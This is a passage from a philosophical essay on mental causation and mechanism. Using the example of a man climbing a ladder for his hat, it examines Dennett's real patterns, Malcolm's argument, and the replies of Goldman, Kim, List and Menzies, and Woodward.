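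The critic can then either say that meaning plays no part in what Bo does, as some people in the fable are willing to, or look for another difference between Bo and the box, for example that the box's sentences have meaning only because people gave them one. Dietrich answers the objection differently in *Semantics and the Computational Paradigm in Cognitive Psychology*. He rejects the idea that computers merely manipulate formal symbols, and argues that a correct account of computation already has to attribute content.

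In *overview of my work in philosophy* (2010), Dennett explains why a syntactic engine should seem to respond to meanings. He says that brains can only approximate such a response, but that evolution can design them to do the right thing very reliably. Al and Bo, who designed the boxes, played the same role as evolution. For Dennett, then, a syntactic engine can "mimic the competence" of one that responds to meanings directly.

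### The intentional stance and real patterns

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three ways to predict what something will do. From the *physical stance*, we work from what it is made of and the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, we assume it will work as designed, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the *intentional stance*, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict it will act accordingly. The neighbour takes this stance when she sees the hat land on the roof and expects the man to fetch a ladder.

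We could take the intentional stance towards anything. We could say, for instance, that a lectern wants to stay where it is, but we gain nothing by saying this because we already knew that it would stay there. Dennett thinks we gain a great deal by taking the stance towards people.

Robert Nozick suggested that super-intelligent Martians might not need the intentional stance, because they could predict everything humans do by tracking particles. Dennett replies with the example of Martians watching a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors. Even if they predict every movement of his fingers on the phone and every vibration of his vocal cords, they miss a real pattern unless they also see that countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. A determined Martian could work out what would have followed from each of those movements, one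 at a time, but he would have no reason to group them until he saw that they were all ways of ordering the shares.

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) says that a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list, even if nobody has thought of that description. His examples are frames of 900 dots that repeat ten black dots and then ten white, with some random errors. Listing the dots one by one takes 900 bits. Stating the rule and then listing the exceptions often takes far fewer, but if there are too many errors, listing the exceptions takes up all the space that the rule saved.

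He then applies this to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule based only on each cell's present state and how many of its eight neighbours are on. Someone could in principle build a chess-playing computer out of these cells. Using the rule, she could predict its behaviour perfectly, but only by calculating the states of a few trillion cells over a few hundred thousand steps. Someone who realised that it was playing chess could often guess its next move in her head, though she would sometimes be wrong, since the program might play badly.

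*Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) argues that the way data scientists actually work undermines the case for using short descriptions as a test of what is real. Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, thinks that real patterns are only part of the answer to a similar puzzle in physics, about how a fluid can be both a continuous substance and a collection of particles. The neighbour's forecast also differs from a short description of Dennett's dots, which gives a pattern and lists the exceptions, whereas she leaves out nearly everything about the man's movements and says only that he will go and get his hat.

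### Whether a compact description names a cause

Even if a pattern is real, a short description of it may not tell us what caused anything. "Ten black, then ten white" is a good summary of Dennett's dots, but it did not cause them to be printed that way. Some of his readers concluded that on his view the contents of beliefs cause nothing. They might have had in mind an example that Lalor (1997), in *It Is What You Think*, quotes from the philosopher Fred Dretske. A brick from Hoboken, New Jersey, breaks a window. Where the brick came from has nothing to do with why the window broke, and perhaps what a belief is about has just as little to do with what it makes someone do.

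The brick example is not much like the black boxes, because bricks from Hoboken are presumably no better at breaking windows than other bricks, whereas the red light follows B's agreement with the sentence very closely. But suppose that every heavy brick in town came from Hoboken and every light one from somewhere else. "It's from Hoboken" would then be a short and reliable way to pick out the bricks that break windows, but it would still not explain why they break them.

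Dennett answers in a footnote to *Real Patterns* that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of this kind has also found a causal power, by which he means a difference in the world that makes a further difference. He says we can test for such a power by changing one thing at a time. A restaurant sign that reads "Free Lunch", for example, will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, where fewer people can read it. Changes to the colour or lettering will affect the crowd less reliably than changes to what passers-by take the sign to mean.

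The first half of this answer is too quick, because the imaginary Hoboken bricks also fit a predictive pattern. The second half is much better. If someone throws a light Hoboken brick at a window, the window survives, so we learn that weight mattered and origin did not. We can test the boxes in a similar way. Changing "Whales don't fly" to "No whale can fly" alters many of the bits, but the light should stay red. Deleting "don't" and fixing the spacing alters fewer bits, but the light turns green. Across many such changes, the light follows the content of the sentence, as B interprets it, rather than the number or position of the altered bits.

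A critic can reply that we changed bits in every one of these tests, and that the computer responded only to bits. This is true, but any test would face the same objection, because if content supervenes on physical facts, nobody can change content while keeping all those facts the same. The Tokyo example has the same limitation, since people who can read English have different brains from people who can't. Tests of this sort can show at most that an effect keeps following content through a wide variety of physical changes.

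Some people think that capturing such regularities is enough for causation. In *Back from the Drawing Board*, Dennett (1993) compares meaning to a sailboat's centre of gravity. No force acts only on that point, and a physicist could calculate what happens to every plank separately, but a low centre of gravity still helps keep the boat from capsizing. Lowering it makes the boat steadier, whether we use lead or stones. Dennett also denies that causal regularities have to be strict laws. His example is that people start cars with keys. Nobody would call this a law of nature, but it was very reliable at the time because cars are valuable, thieves exist and locks are cheap.

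There is also a more mathematical argument for taking large-scale causes seriously. *I figured out how to engineer emergence* describes a theory, first published in 2013, that causal links between large-scale features of a system can be stronger than links between its small-scale features, because noise affects them less. The boxes illustrate the general idea. If we press *a*, the chance that box A will send any particular string is tiny, but the chance that it will send a string that B classifies as true is about 999,999,999 in a billion. This advantage disappears once the string is in the wire, because the exact string and the state of B's memory then determine, without noise, which light will flash.

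The opposing answer is that content is a very good summary of the physical causes, not an additional cause. On each occasion, voltages in the wire and in box B turn on the light, and they would do so even if nobody had a convenient way to describe them. The summary is useful because people cannot work through a few billion operations in their heads, but they can use the content of the sentence to identify which of the possible strings would have had the same effect.

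Dennett sometimes came close to saying this himself. In a 1990 paper that Lalor quotes, he wrote that meanings "cannot directly cause things to happen", though evolution and learning can make them correspond to structures that do. Lalor thinks Dennett conceded too much, because what a mental state can cause depends on the person's surroundings as well as the brain.

The concession is easier to defend about a single flash than about the regularity. An engineer can explain why the light went red just now by tracing the string through box B, without mentioning what the string means. But the engineer could print out a billion such traces without explaining why *a* keeps producing red flashes although the strings are always different. Similarly, the neighbour can leave the man's muscles to the physiologist, but the physiologist's record of the climb would not show what she knows, which is that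 the man would probably have gone to look for a rake if the ladder had been missing.

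## Whether a complete physical explanation leaves reasons nothing to explain

Dennett holds that the physiologist's record of the climb leaves out a pattern that the neighbour can see. Malcolm thought the conflict between the physiologist's account and the neighbour's was much more serious. He argued that if a physiologist could completely explain the man's movements on the ladder, then "he wanted his hat" would not explain them at all.

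### Malcolm's argument

Malcolm supposes that mechanism is true, so that some neurophysiological theory explains every movement the man makes. His argument then goes roughly as follows:

1. The theory gives a sufficient cause for each of the man's movements on the ladder.
2. These causes are states of his nervous system, and the theory does not mention desires or intentions.
3. So, given the state of his nervous system, he would have moved up the ladder in the same way even if he had not intended to get his hat.
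4. One thing causes another only if the second would not have happened without the first.
5. So his intention did not cause his movements, and it is not even part of their explanation.

Malcolm compares this to a man who turns a doorknob just as a hidden electric mechanism opens the door. The mechanism is not connected to the knob, so the man did not open the door. If a second mechanism turned the knob, he did not turn it either. He can still say that he moved his hand, but a neurophysiologist could then give a complete explanation of that movement too.

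Melden thought that explanations by reasons and physical explanations could not conflict, because the first are about actions and the second about bodily movements. Malcolm agreed that they use different concepts, but thought they conflict once people use both to explain the same event, such as a man's climb up a ladder.

We might also expect the neural explanation to underlie the neighbour's. In Malcolm's example of one law underlying another, going without food for a certain time always makes people hungry, but only because it starves their cells, and starved cells make people hungry even if they have just eaten. The law about cells is then more basic. Malcolm denied that neural laws could be more basic than the principles that connect wants with actions. If a man wants his hat, believes he has to climb a ladder to get it, and there is nothing at all to stop him, he climbs. Malcolm thought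 this was true because of what "want" means, so it could not depend on how neurons happen to behave.

He may be right about the principle, but we learn little about the man from it. A widow has, by definition, lost her spouse, but whether Mrs Jones is a widow may depend on the state of her husband's arteries. Similarly, whether the man wants his hat may depend on the state of his neurons.

*Malcolm's Argument*, a teaching page from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, extends the reasoning to machines. Everything a machine does has something like a neurophysiological explanation, so if Malcolm is right, no machine can act autonomously. Like the conclusion about the man, this one depends on step 3.

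### Goldman's reply

The American philosopher Alvin Goldman rejected step 3. He agreed that a want can cause behaviour only if it is necessary for that behaviour, leaving aside cases where two causes would each have been enough. But he denied that a sufficient neural cause makes the want unnecessary.

Suppose a parking machine charges a pound for a ticket. Putting in a two-pound coin is sufficient to get one, and putting in at least a pound is necessary. These facts are compatible because putting in a two-pound coin is a way of putting in at least a pound. Similarly, being in a certain neural state may be a way of wanting one's hat, or the laws of nature may guarantee that anyone in that state wants his hat. In either case, if the man had not wanted his hat, he would not have been in that neural state. The electric door is different because its mechanism would have opened it whatever the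 man did with the knob.

Malcolm had considered a reply of this kind from philosophers who identify the man's intention with the neural state that moves him. He thought their view was not even a meaningful hypothesis, because to verify it someone would have to find out whether the intention is located in the man's brain, and he thought it made no sense to look for an intention there. He also considered the claim that *having* the intention is the same event as being in the neural state. Its supporters would have to explain how two properties could turn out to be one, rather than two that always occur together.

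The demand for a location seems too strict. Physicists identified the temperature of a gas with the average energy of its molecules without first having to find out where the temperature was. The question about properties is harder, especially if people with different brains can have the same intention. But Goldman's reply requires only that the man would not have been in the neural state without the intention, not that the two are identical.

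This also limits what the reply can establish. According to *epiphenomenalism*, brain events cause mental events, but mental events have no effects. An epiphenomenalist can agree that the man would not have climbed without his intention, because without it he would have lacked the brain state that causes both. Malcolm objected that epiphenomenalism would allow a world in which people always did the opposite of what they intended, which he thought absurd. Even if he was right, epiphenomenalism shows that something can be necessary for an effect, in Goldman's sense, without helping to bring it about. Goldman therefore refutes Malcolm's reason for thinking that the want had no effect, but does not prove that it had one.

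### Kim's exclusion argument

Kim's argument does not depend on step 3. He could accept that the man would not have climbed without wanting his hat, and still ask what the want contributed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Malcolm with introducing the main principle behind the argument in its modern form, and sets out the problem as four claims that each seem plausible but apparently cannot all be true. Applied to the man, they are:

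1. *Mental causation:* his wanting his hat causes some of his bodily movements.
2. *Physical completeness:* each of those movements has a sufficient physical cause.
3. *Irreducibility:* his wanting his hat is distinct from any physical cause of the movements.
4. *Exclusion:* if an event has a sufficient cause, nothing else causes it at the same time, except in cases of genuine overdetermination.

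In genuine overdetermination, two independent processes cause the same effect, as when lightning strikes a house just as someone drops a lit match in the rubbish. The man's desire is not independent of his brain, so the exception does not apply to him.

| Reply | Claim it denies | What it implies about the man |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epiphenomenalism | 1 | His want is a by-product of his brain and moves nothing |
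| Interactionist dualism | 2 | Some of his movements have no sufficient physical cause |
| Reductionism | 3 | His want is one of the physical causes |
| Compatibilism | 4 | His want and his brain state can both be causes |

Claim 1 is hard to deny. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that we could hardly hold people responsible for what their bodies do if their decisions played no part in it. Another argument, from evolution, is that organisms usually inherit traits that help them survive and reproduce, and a want that had no effects could not help them do either.

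A great deal of physiology supports claim 2. The usual argument for claim 3 is that very different brains can be in the same mental state. For example, a shark and a human can both be hungry for fish. A reductionist can still identify each particular want with a particular brain event, as Davidson did in his anomalous monism. But it then remains unclear whether the event's meaning contributes to its effects.

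Compatibilists deny claim 4, and they have to explain how the want can also be a cause. Baumgartner quotes Kim's challenge to them in *Interventionist Causal Exclusion and Non-reductive Physicalism*. Kim says there is only one causal process, from one physical state to the next, and asks what entitles the mental state to "a free ride on the causal chain".

The argument also seems to prove too much, because it would apply equally to banking crises, blood types and air pressure, which depend on physical facts about much smaller things. If claim 4 is true, and a banking crisis is distinct from the particles that make it up, then no banking crisis has ever put anyone out of work. That is a reason to doubt claim 4, but it does not show what is wrong with the claim.

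### Causes as difference-makers

List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, argue that claim 4 seems obvious only because people have not said what they mean by "cause". They propose that a cause is something that makes a difference to its effect. On their definition, F makes a difference to G if two conditions hold:

- (i) if F were present, G would be present;
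- (ii) if F were absent, G would be absent.

They illustrate this with a drug that cures everyone who takes at least 150 milligrams and nobody who takes less. A patient takes 150 milligrams and recovers. "He took more than 50 milligrams" fails condition (i), since a patient who takes 100 does not recover. "He took exactly 150 milligrams" fails condition (ii), since he might have taken 200 and recovered anyway. "He took at least 150 milligrams" meets both conditions.

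We assess these conditions by considering situations that are relevantly similar to the actual one. On the philosopher David Lewis's standard theory of counterfactuals, condition (i) is automatically true whenever F and G both occur, because no other situation is as similar to the actual one as it is to itself. List and Menzies allow other situations to count as equally close, so condition (i) then requires G to occur in all of the closest situations where F does.

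Now suppose that two brain states, p1 and p2, can each *realise* the man's intention to climb the ladder, meaning that being in either state is a way of having that intention. He is in p1, and he climbs. Whether his intention or p1 made the difference depends on what would have happened without each.

Suppose that if he had not been in p1, he would have been in p2 and would still have climbed. His intention then meets both conditions, because he climbs however the intention is physically realized and stays on the ground if he lacks it. But p1 fails condition (ii), because he would have climbed without it. The intention made a difference and p1 did not, even though p1 was sufficient for the climb. List and Menzies call this *downwards exclusion* because the mental cause excludes the physical one.

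The case can be changed so that without p1 he would have had no intention to climb, perhaps because his brain could have reached p2 only if he had grown up differently. He would then have stayed on the ground without p1, so p1 meets condition (ii) and makes a difference. The intention still makes a difference, because in the closest situations where he has it he is in p1 and climbs, and without it he does not climb. The climb therefore has two difference-making causes, one of which supervenes on the other, a combination that claim 4 rules out.

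The conditions can also yield the answer Kim expected. Suppose the man could easily have been in p2, but people in p2 just hesitate at the foot of the ladder and don't climb. The intention would then not be enough to make him climb, so it fails condition (i), while p1 meets both conditions.

| What would have happened without p1 | Does the intention make a difference? | Does p1? |
| --- | --- | --- |
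| He would have been in p2 and climbed | Yes | No |
| He would have had no intention and stayed on the ground | Yes | Yes |
| He would have been in p2 and dithered | No | Yes |

On this account of causation, whether a physical cause excludes a mental one depends on how the particular brain works, so nobody can tell just by thinking about the word "cause". List and Menzies think that wants and intentions are usually like the first row, because we expect claims about mental causes to hold however the brain realises the mental state.

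As evidence, List and Menzies describe experiments by Richard Andersen and colleagues at the California Institute of Technology. Andersen's group recorded the activity of neurons in monkeys' brains and used a program to predict from it which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. The program was right 67.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 12.5 per cent for random guessing. It used average firing rates, and very different sequences of firing can produce the same average. If the exact sequence that occurred had not occurred, another with the same average could have, and the monkey would presumably have reached for the same target. List and Menzies conclude that the monkey's intention caused the reach and the exact sequence did not.

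But the average firing rate also seems to meet both conditions, and it is a physical property. The example therefore shows that the most detailed physical description does not always identify the cause, but it does not show that the intention made a difference no physical property made. A sceptic can make the same point about the man, since being in "p1 or p2" makes exactly the same difference as having the intention. If p1 and p2 have nothing in common except that both are ways of intending to get the hat, "p1 or p2" is hardly a rival explanation, because it only lists the ways of having the intention. If neuroscientists found that both involve the same average firing rate, that rate would be a real rival, or perhaps the finding would be a reason to identify the intention with it. List and Menzies accept that some mental properties may be identical with physical ones.

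Kim objected that the dispute is about causes that *produce* their effects, and that production is stronger than mere dependence. List and Menzies reply that he never explains what production is. Guaranteeing the effect is not enough, since a man who takes a contraceptive pill is guaranteed not to become pregnant, but the pill has nothing to do with it. Kim could say that production involves a physical process running from cause to effect, but then it would be hard to explain how a gardener's failure to water his plants can kill them.

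### Pigeons, poison and proportion

List and Menzies developed the philosopher Stephen Yablo's idea that a cause should be *proportional* to its effect, meaning specific enough to bring it about but no more specific. In Yablo's best-known example, a pigeon trained to peck at anything red is shown a scarlet patch and pecks. The patch's being scarlet was enough to make the pigeon peck, but calling it the cause would be misleading, because the pigeon would have pecked at crimson too. The proportional cause is that the patch was red. If the pigeon had learned to peck only at scarlet, the patch's being red would not be specific enough. On Yablo's view, the man's intention is like the patch's being red, and his exact brain state is like its being scarlet.

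McDonnell objects in *Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality* that if causes had to be proportional, a great many ordinary causal claims would be false. For example, drinking hemlock would not have caused Socrates' death, because other poisons would have killed him too, so the proportional cause is that he drank poison. Similarly, a dog's bark would not have caused a baby to wake if any loud noise would have woken it.

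List and Menzies could reply that Socrates would not have drunk another poison if there had been no hemlock. But in the pigeon case, they simply assume that without the scarlet patch there would have been another red one. McDonnell sees no reason to treat the two cases differently.

In McDonnell's other main example, two children want to break a window. Suzy throws the only rock and breaks the window, but if she had not thrown it, Billy would have, and he never misses. Everyone agrees that Suzy's throw broke the window, yet it fails condition (ii), because the window would have broken without it. List and Menzies set aside cases with backup causes, but such cases are common when people act for reasons, as with the man who would have gone up anyway to clear his gutters.

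So the two conditions cannot fully account for causation. McDonnell suggests that proportionality is a mark of good explanations, not a requirement for being a cause. If so, List and Menzies lose their answer to the exclusion argument, which is about causes. But proportionality would still support the neighbour about explanation. "He wanted his hat" could explain the climb better than an exact description of his neurons, even if both describe causes.

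### Woodward's version and Baumgartner's objection

The philosopher of science James Woodward has a more permissive theory, *interventionism*. Roughly, one thing causes another if some possible intervention on the first would change the second. Redness and scarletness both pass this test, since replacing the scarlet patch with a green one changes both and stops the pigeon from pecking. Both can therefore be causes, and neither excludes the other. In *Intervening in the Exclusion Argument* (2014), Woodward defends a response to Kim that differs in some respects from List and Menzies'. McDonnell quotes a later paper in which Woodward says that proportionality is not necessary for causation, and that there is therefore no downwards exclusion.

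Woodward uses proportionality to choose between explanations. *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem* (Franklin-Hall 2016) describes his view as holding that good explanations cite causes that are "just enough" for their effects. Franklin-Hall objects that what counts as just enough depends on which alternatives we consider. If the patch could only have been scarlet or cyan, "it was scarlet" fits the pigeon's behaviour perfectly. Defenders of proportionality reply that the alternatives must include every colour the patch could have been. This seems reasonable, and it makes redness the better explanation again.

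Baumgartner argues that Woodward's theory, as he first published it in 2003, implies that wants do not cause actions at all. To intervene on a want in the strict sense, someone must change it without also changing any cause of the action that works by a different route. Applied to the man, Baumgartner's argument runs:

1. The want causes the climb only if someone could change the want while holding fixed every cause of the climb that does not lie on a causal path from the want to the climb.
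2. The want supervenes on a brain state that is distinct from it, and supervenience is not a causal relation, so the brain state does not lie on such a path.
3. The brain state is a cause of the climb.
4. Because of supervenience, nobody could change the want while holding the brain state fixed.
5. So the want does not cause the climb.

This argument assumes less than Kim's, because it does not require the brain state to be a sufficient cause and does not rule out overdetermination. If either of two neurons is enough to make a third fire, interventionism can count both as causes, because an experimenter could hold one fixed while changing the other. But nobody could do this with a want and the brain state that realises it.

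Baumgartner also explains why people find this hard to accept. If a man is reaching for the phone to make a risky investment, and someone tells him about a financial crash, his arm relaxes. The news changed his brain as well as his belief, so it was no more an intervention in the strict sense than the shout to the man on the ladder was, even though it is natural to say that someone intervened on his belief.

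In a 2008 paper, Woodward suggested that if an intervention is impossible in principle, the causal claim it would test has no clear meaning. Baumgartner replied that this does not help people who think wants cause actions, because it makes their claim meaningless instead of false.

### Letting the brain change with the want

Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, answers that exclusion arguments rest on a mistake about what to hold fixed. Vaassen (2023), in *Mental Causation for Standard Dualists*, illustrates the reasoning with smoking. Smokers with tar-stained fingers get more lung cancer, and people who stop smoking lose both the stains and some of the risk. To find out whether stains cause cancer, we have to change them while holding smoking fixed, for example by scrubbing the fingers. Otherwise we might mistake an effect of smoking for an effect of the stains.

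No experiment could change a want without changing its brain state, so there is no reason to hold the brain state fixed when testing whether the want causes an action. If we did have to hold it fixed, a banking crisis could not cause unemployment either, because we would also have to hold fixed the physical events that make up the crisis.

Vaassen argues that dualists can use the same defence if laws of nature tie each mental state to a brain state. This weakens the defence as an argument for physicalism, and may also suggest that interventionism makes it too easy for something to count as a cause. Vaassen accepts that critics may want causes to have more "oomph", but points out that physicalists usually rely on the same kind of theory.

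Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024), in *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*, think the exclusion argument still works under a further restriction that Woodward proposed. He said we should test causal claims only with sets of variables that we could change independently of one another, so a want and its brain state should never appear in the same set. Gebharter and Sekatskaya accept this rule and start with a set in which the want causes the climb. If we replace the want with its brain state, the new set also satisfies the rule, and there the brain state causes the climb. But anything that changes the want also changes the brain state, so an intervention on the want would affect the climb by two routes, which the definition of an intervention does not allow.

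Woodward answers by changing the definition to allow this. Baumgartner replied in 2018 that nobody could then tell whether the climb changed because of the want, the brain state or both. He is right that no experiment could separate their effects. But the same is true of a banking crisis and the particles that make it up, and that gives us no particular reason to think the crisis did nothing.

Gebharter and Sekatskaya prefer to weaken supervenience. They suggest a brain state might only make a mental state more or less likely. Their model has four possible brain states, in which a person's chances of having a given mental state are 75, 50, 25 and 0 per cent. Something could then change the man's want without changing his brain state, so a strict intervention on the want is possible after all. They point out that philosophers once thought causes had to guarantee their effects but now mostly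 accept causes that only make them likely. They think philosophers could come to accept a similar change to supervenience.

Defending the man's reasons this way would have a serious drawback, because if changing his want could affect his legs while his brain stayed the same, physical completeness would be false. Gebharter and Sekatskaya acknowledge this, and say that someone who wants to keep completeness could hold that mental states affect only other mental states. But then the man's wanting the hat would not help move his legs.

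### When a want adds something

It seems better to let the brain state change along with the want, but then properties that aren't causes can be counted as causes. Vaassen's example is a wire that connects a keyboard to a screen. The wire's electrons make it both opaque and able to conduct electricity. If someone replaces it with a strand of clear plastic, pressing the "p" key no longer makes a "p" appear. This intervention on the wire's opacity changes what appears on the screen, although the opacity had nothing to do with it. Perhaps the meaning of the man's brain state is like the opacity of the wire, and changes in meaning seem to matter only because the brain changes too.

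Woodward's later work contains a test that can tell such cases apart. Rellihan (2024), in *Functionalism, interventionism, and higher-order causation*, calls it *conditional irrelevance*. Once we know the higher-level fact, further variation in the physical details must make no difference to the effect. For example, once we know the temperature of a gas in a sealed container, the speed of each molecule makes no difference to the pressure. The wire's opacity fails this test because, even if we know that a wire is opaque, it matters a great deal whether it is copper or black rubber. The man's intention passes if he would climb whether p1 or p2 realised it, and fails if people in p2 only dither.

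Rellihan argues that if functionalism is true, mental states fail Woodward's tests for causation. Functionalists define pain partly by its effects, such as wincing, and Rellihan thinks this means pain is not distinct enough from those effects to cause them. Similarly, if wanting a hat back partly consists in tending to do what will get it back, the want might not be distinct enough from the climb to cause it.

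This resembles the logical connection argument, and the same reply has some force, since the man could want his hat without climbing. But that reply does not rebut Rellihan's further argument that functional states fail the test of conditional irrelevance. Two brain states might both count as wanting a hat because they share many causes and effects, yet differ in whether they lead to a particular action.

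The result of the test also depends on what we are trying to explain. If the question is why the man went up the ladder, it may make no difference whether p1 or p2 realised his intention. If the question is why his left foot reached the third rung at a particular moment, the details of his nerves and muscles probably matter, and his wanting the hat is not enough to explain it. Malcolm said that, if mechanism were true, the man would have moved "in exactly this way" without his intention. But even with the intention, he might easily have moved slightly differently and still gone up to get his hat.

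## Whether determinism matters to explanation by reasons

Many people have determinism in mind when they doubt that reasons matter. If the distant past and the laws of nature had already fixed that the man would go up the ladder, his wanting the hat seems to have come too late to make a difference. We can test whether determinism is the source of the problem by removing it from the example.

### A climb left partly to chance

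Suppose that physics is indeterministic, and that this affects what happens in the man's brain. At ten past three he sees his hat on the roof. Given the exact state of his brain and surroundings, there is a 90 per cent chance that he will climb the ladder and a 10 per cent chance that he will go back to his newspaper. He climbs the ladder, though nothing in the past determined that he would.

Malcolm's argument, as he worded it, does not apply here, because it starts from a sufficient cause of the man's movements and now there isn't one. But a critic can restate this exclusion argument by replacing "is sufficient for" with "fixes the chance of". A physicist could work out the 90 per cent chance without mentioning that the man wanted his hat. If the want raised the chance above 90 per cent, physical causes did not fix the chance, and physical completeness is false. If the chance stayed at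 90 per cent, the want seems to have added nothing.

The replies to that argument also carry over. Let p1 be the man's brain state, which realises his want, and suppose that he would almost certainly have stayed on the ground if he had not wanted his hat:

- P(climb | p1) = P(climb | p1 and he wants his hat) = 0.9
- P(climb | he does not want his hat) = 0.01

The critic relies on the first line and the defender of reasons on the second. Replacing 0.9 with 1 and 0.01 with 0 gives the deterministic case, which strengthens neither side's argument.

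Dennett (1973), in *Mechanism and Responsibility*, imagines a kick in the pants that looks well aimed, until a doctor shows that an epileptic discharge in the kicker's brain contracted his leg muscles. We then stop looking for his motive, whether or not the discharge was random. Dennett therefore thought mechanical explanation a more serious threat to responsibility than determinism, which goes "in and out of fashion".

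Helen Steward thinks that determinism matters. List (2023) explains in *Agential possibilities* that, for her, to act is to settle something that was open until then, such as whether one has tea or coffee. On this view, a deterministic world would have no agents because nothing would be left to settle. List sees the appeal of this argument, but he points out that a random event in someone's brain that tipped her towards coffee would not give her control over what she drank. Even if Steward is right that agents need an open future, we would still need to ask what an agent's intention adds to its neural causes.

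### Whether anyone can assert mechanism

If mechanism rules out the man's purpose in climbing the ladder, it also rules out the purposes of people who argue for mechanism. In the last part of his paper, Malcolm turned this into an argument:

1. If mechanism is true, nobody ever does anything for a purpose.
2. If nobody does anything for a purpose, nobody does anything intentionally.
3. To assert something is to utter a sentence intentionally.
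4. So if mechanism is true, nobody asserts anything.
5. So anyone who asserts that mechanism is true asserts something false.

Step 1 comes from Malcolm's argument about the ladder. Step 2 needs a defence, because people do some things, such as rocking in a chair, intentionally but for no further purpose. Malcolm answers that these activities have parts. Someone painting a wall dips her brush in order to paint the wall, even if she has no purpose in painting it, so without purposes there could be no painting. He admits that he cannot prove this for every kind of action.

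He describes a second paradox. To assert something on rational grounds is to assert it for a reason, so if mechanism were true, nobody could have rational grounds for asserting it.

Similarly, a man who says he is unconscious makes his statement false by saying it. But his wife can truly say that he is unconscious, whereas if Malcolm is right, nobody can truly assert mechanism, because anyone who asserted it would be a counterexample. A speaker could avoid this only by claiming that mechanism is true of everyone else.

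Malcolm did not think this showed that mechanism is false. The universe might have contained only creatures whose movements a neurophysiological theory could completely explain. Mechanism would then have been true, with nobody to assert it. Similarly, "there are no living things" was once true, although nobody could ever have said it truly.

But Malcolm's premises support a stronger conclusion than he drew. People do assert things, so if steps 1 to 4 are right, mechanism is false. Just by listening to a conversation, we could learn that no neurophysiological theory of the kind he imagined will ever succeed. Malcolm knew that some philosophers would accept this, but he held back because whether such a theory is true seemed to be something for scientists to discover.

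That is a good reason to suspect one of the steps, most obviously step 1. If Goldman was right that a neural state can be sufficient for the climb while the want is also necessary for it, mechanism does not rule out purposes, and people can assert mechanism for good reasons. The argument about assertion therefore gives no independent support to the argument about the ladder. Churchland's critics accused him of refuting himself in a similar way, but he had suggested that there are no beliefs, which a mechanist need not do.

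Malcolm ended his paper by admitting that he was not entirely convinced. He had not proved that the two kinds of explanation are incompatible, and he hoped that someone would convincingly defend their compatibility. He was still troubled that sounds tend to stop seeming like speech when we think of neurons causing them, especially if we imagine a technician controlling the process.

*Agents, Mechanisms, and Other Minds* answers this with an example adapted from the philosopher H. H. Price, in which the rustling leaves of an oak form intelligible sentences. If we find wires running from the tree to a hidden control panel, we conclude that the person at the panel is talking. If botanists instead find a control centre inside the tree that combines signals from its sense organs with stored memories and moves the leaves accordingly, we have reason to think that the oak itself is talking, and finding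 the mechanism helps to persuade us. The sounds in Malcolm's example seem less like speech because the technician is another agent, whose purposes have replaced the speaker's.

Dennett thought that Malcolm and several other philosophers had shown only that nobody can regard everyone, himself included, as lacking beliefs and intentions, because holding any view of the world involves having beliefs. It does not follow that mechanism is false of human beings, or that there will always be someone with beliefs. We might all turn into zombies next week.

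### When a mechanical explanation displaces a reason

In another of Dennett's examples, a man never says the word "father" and seems surprised that he can't. A psychoanalyst suspects unconscious hatred, and a layman suspects a bet. Then a neurosurgeon finds a tiny lesion in the speech centre of the man's brain, and the other two have to give up their explanations.

Dennett thinks a mechanical explanation does not always displace an explanation by reasons. Cases like this mislead us, he thinks, because something has broken down in each of them and the mechanical explanation is short. If a physiologist handed us twenty volumes on the system that controls a man's behaviour, we could not conclude that the man never acts for reasons. Physical causes make a calculator display 108 when someone multiplies 18 by 6, and the answer is still correct.

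In Malcolm's comparison with the electric door, neurons correspond to the hidden mechanism. *Agents, Mechanisms, and Other Minds* points out that to show that the man did not open the door, we must find the mechanism and also establish that his hand had no connection with it. Similarly, finding the neurons that move his hand does not show that they are unconnected with his intention.

Some physiological discoveries do show that the reason someone gives for a movement does not explain it. When someone touches a hot stove, her hand starts to pull away before the signal reaches her brain and she feels pain. She may say that she pulled her hand away because it hurt, but the pain was not her reason.

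Dennett proposes to tell such cases apart by asking whether words have their effect as information or by a route that bypasses their meaning. If you creep up behind someone and yell "flinch, please!" in his ear, he will flinch, but he will not be doing as you asked. Arguments affect causal chains all the time, by way of the air, the listener's eardrums and her brain, so Dennett rejects the saying that you can argue with a person but not with a causal chain.

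The man on the ladder passes this test, as he passed Pylyshyn's similar one, but the epileptic kicker fails it because nothing he could have learned about his victim would have stopped his leg.

Dennett also imagines a surgeon implanting in Tom the belief that he has an older brother in Cleveland. Tom mentions the brother at a party, but when someone asks the brother's name, he is baffled, because he remembers being an only child. If Tom is still rational, he drops the belief at once. To make it last, the surgeon would have to add many other beliefs and remove some of Tom's memories, or else damage his ability to reason. Like Davidson, Dennett thinks a belief has to fit with the person's other beliefs.

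These examples are good evidence that a complete physiological explanation and an explanation by reasons can both be true of the same action. They are weaker evidence that meaning contributes to the action, because Stich could describe the difference between information and a short circuit syntactically, by saying that information takes long paths through many inner states and a short circuit takes short paths that bypass them.

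Dennett and Malcolm both assumed that a complete neurophysiology would not mention purposes. Taylor questions this in *How is mechanism conceivable?* (1985), where he asks whether a neurophysiological account of behaviour must be mechanist. He thinks our common-sense views about mechanism conflict. There seems to be no limit to what body chemistry and neurophysiology could explain, and "mechanistic explanation" can sound redundant, since other kinds of account don't seem to help us predict or control anything. Yet people are alarmed by what a complete mechanistic account would show about them.

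If the answer to Taylor's question is no, Malcolm's conflict might never arise. Physiologists already describe circuits as detecting edges or correcting errors. Perhaps this language is only shorthand that they could replace with descriptions of cells and chemicals. But if they needed it to state their best laws, a complete theory of the nervous system might not be mechanist in Malcolm's sense. Determinism would not settle whether the theory was mechanist, because a law without exceptions could still mention goals.

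### Whether the man could have stayed on the ground

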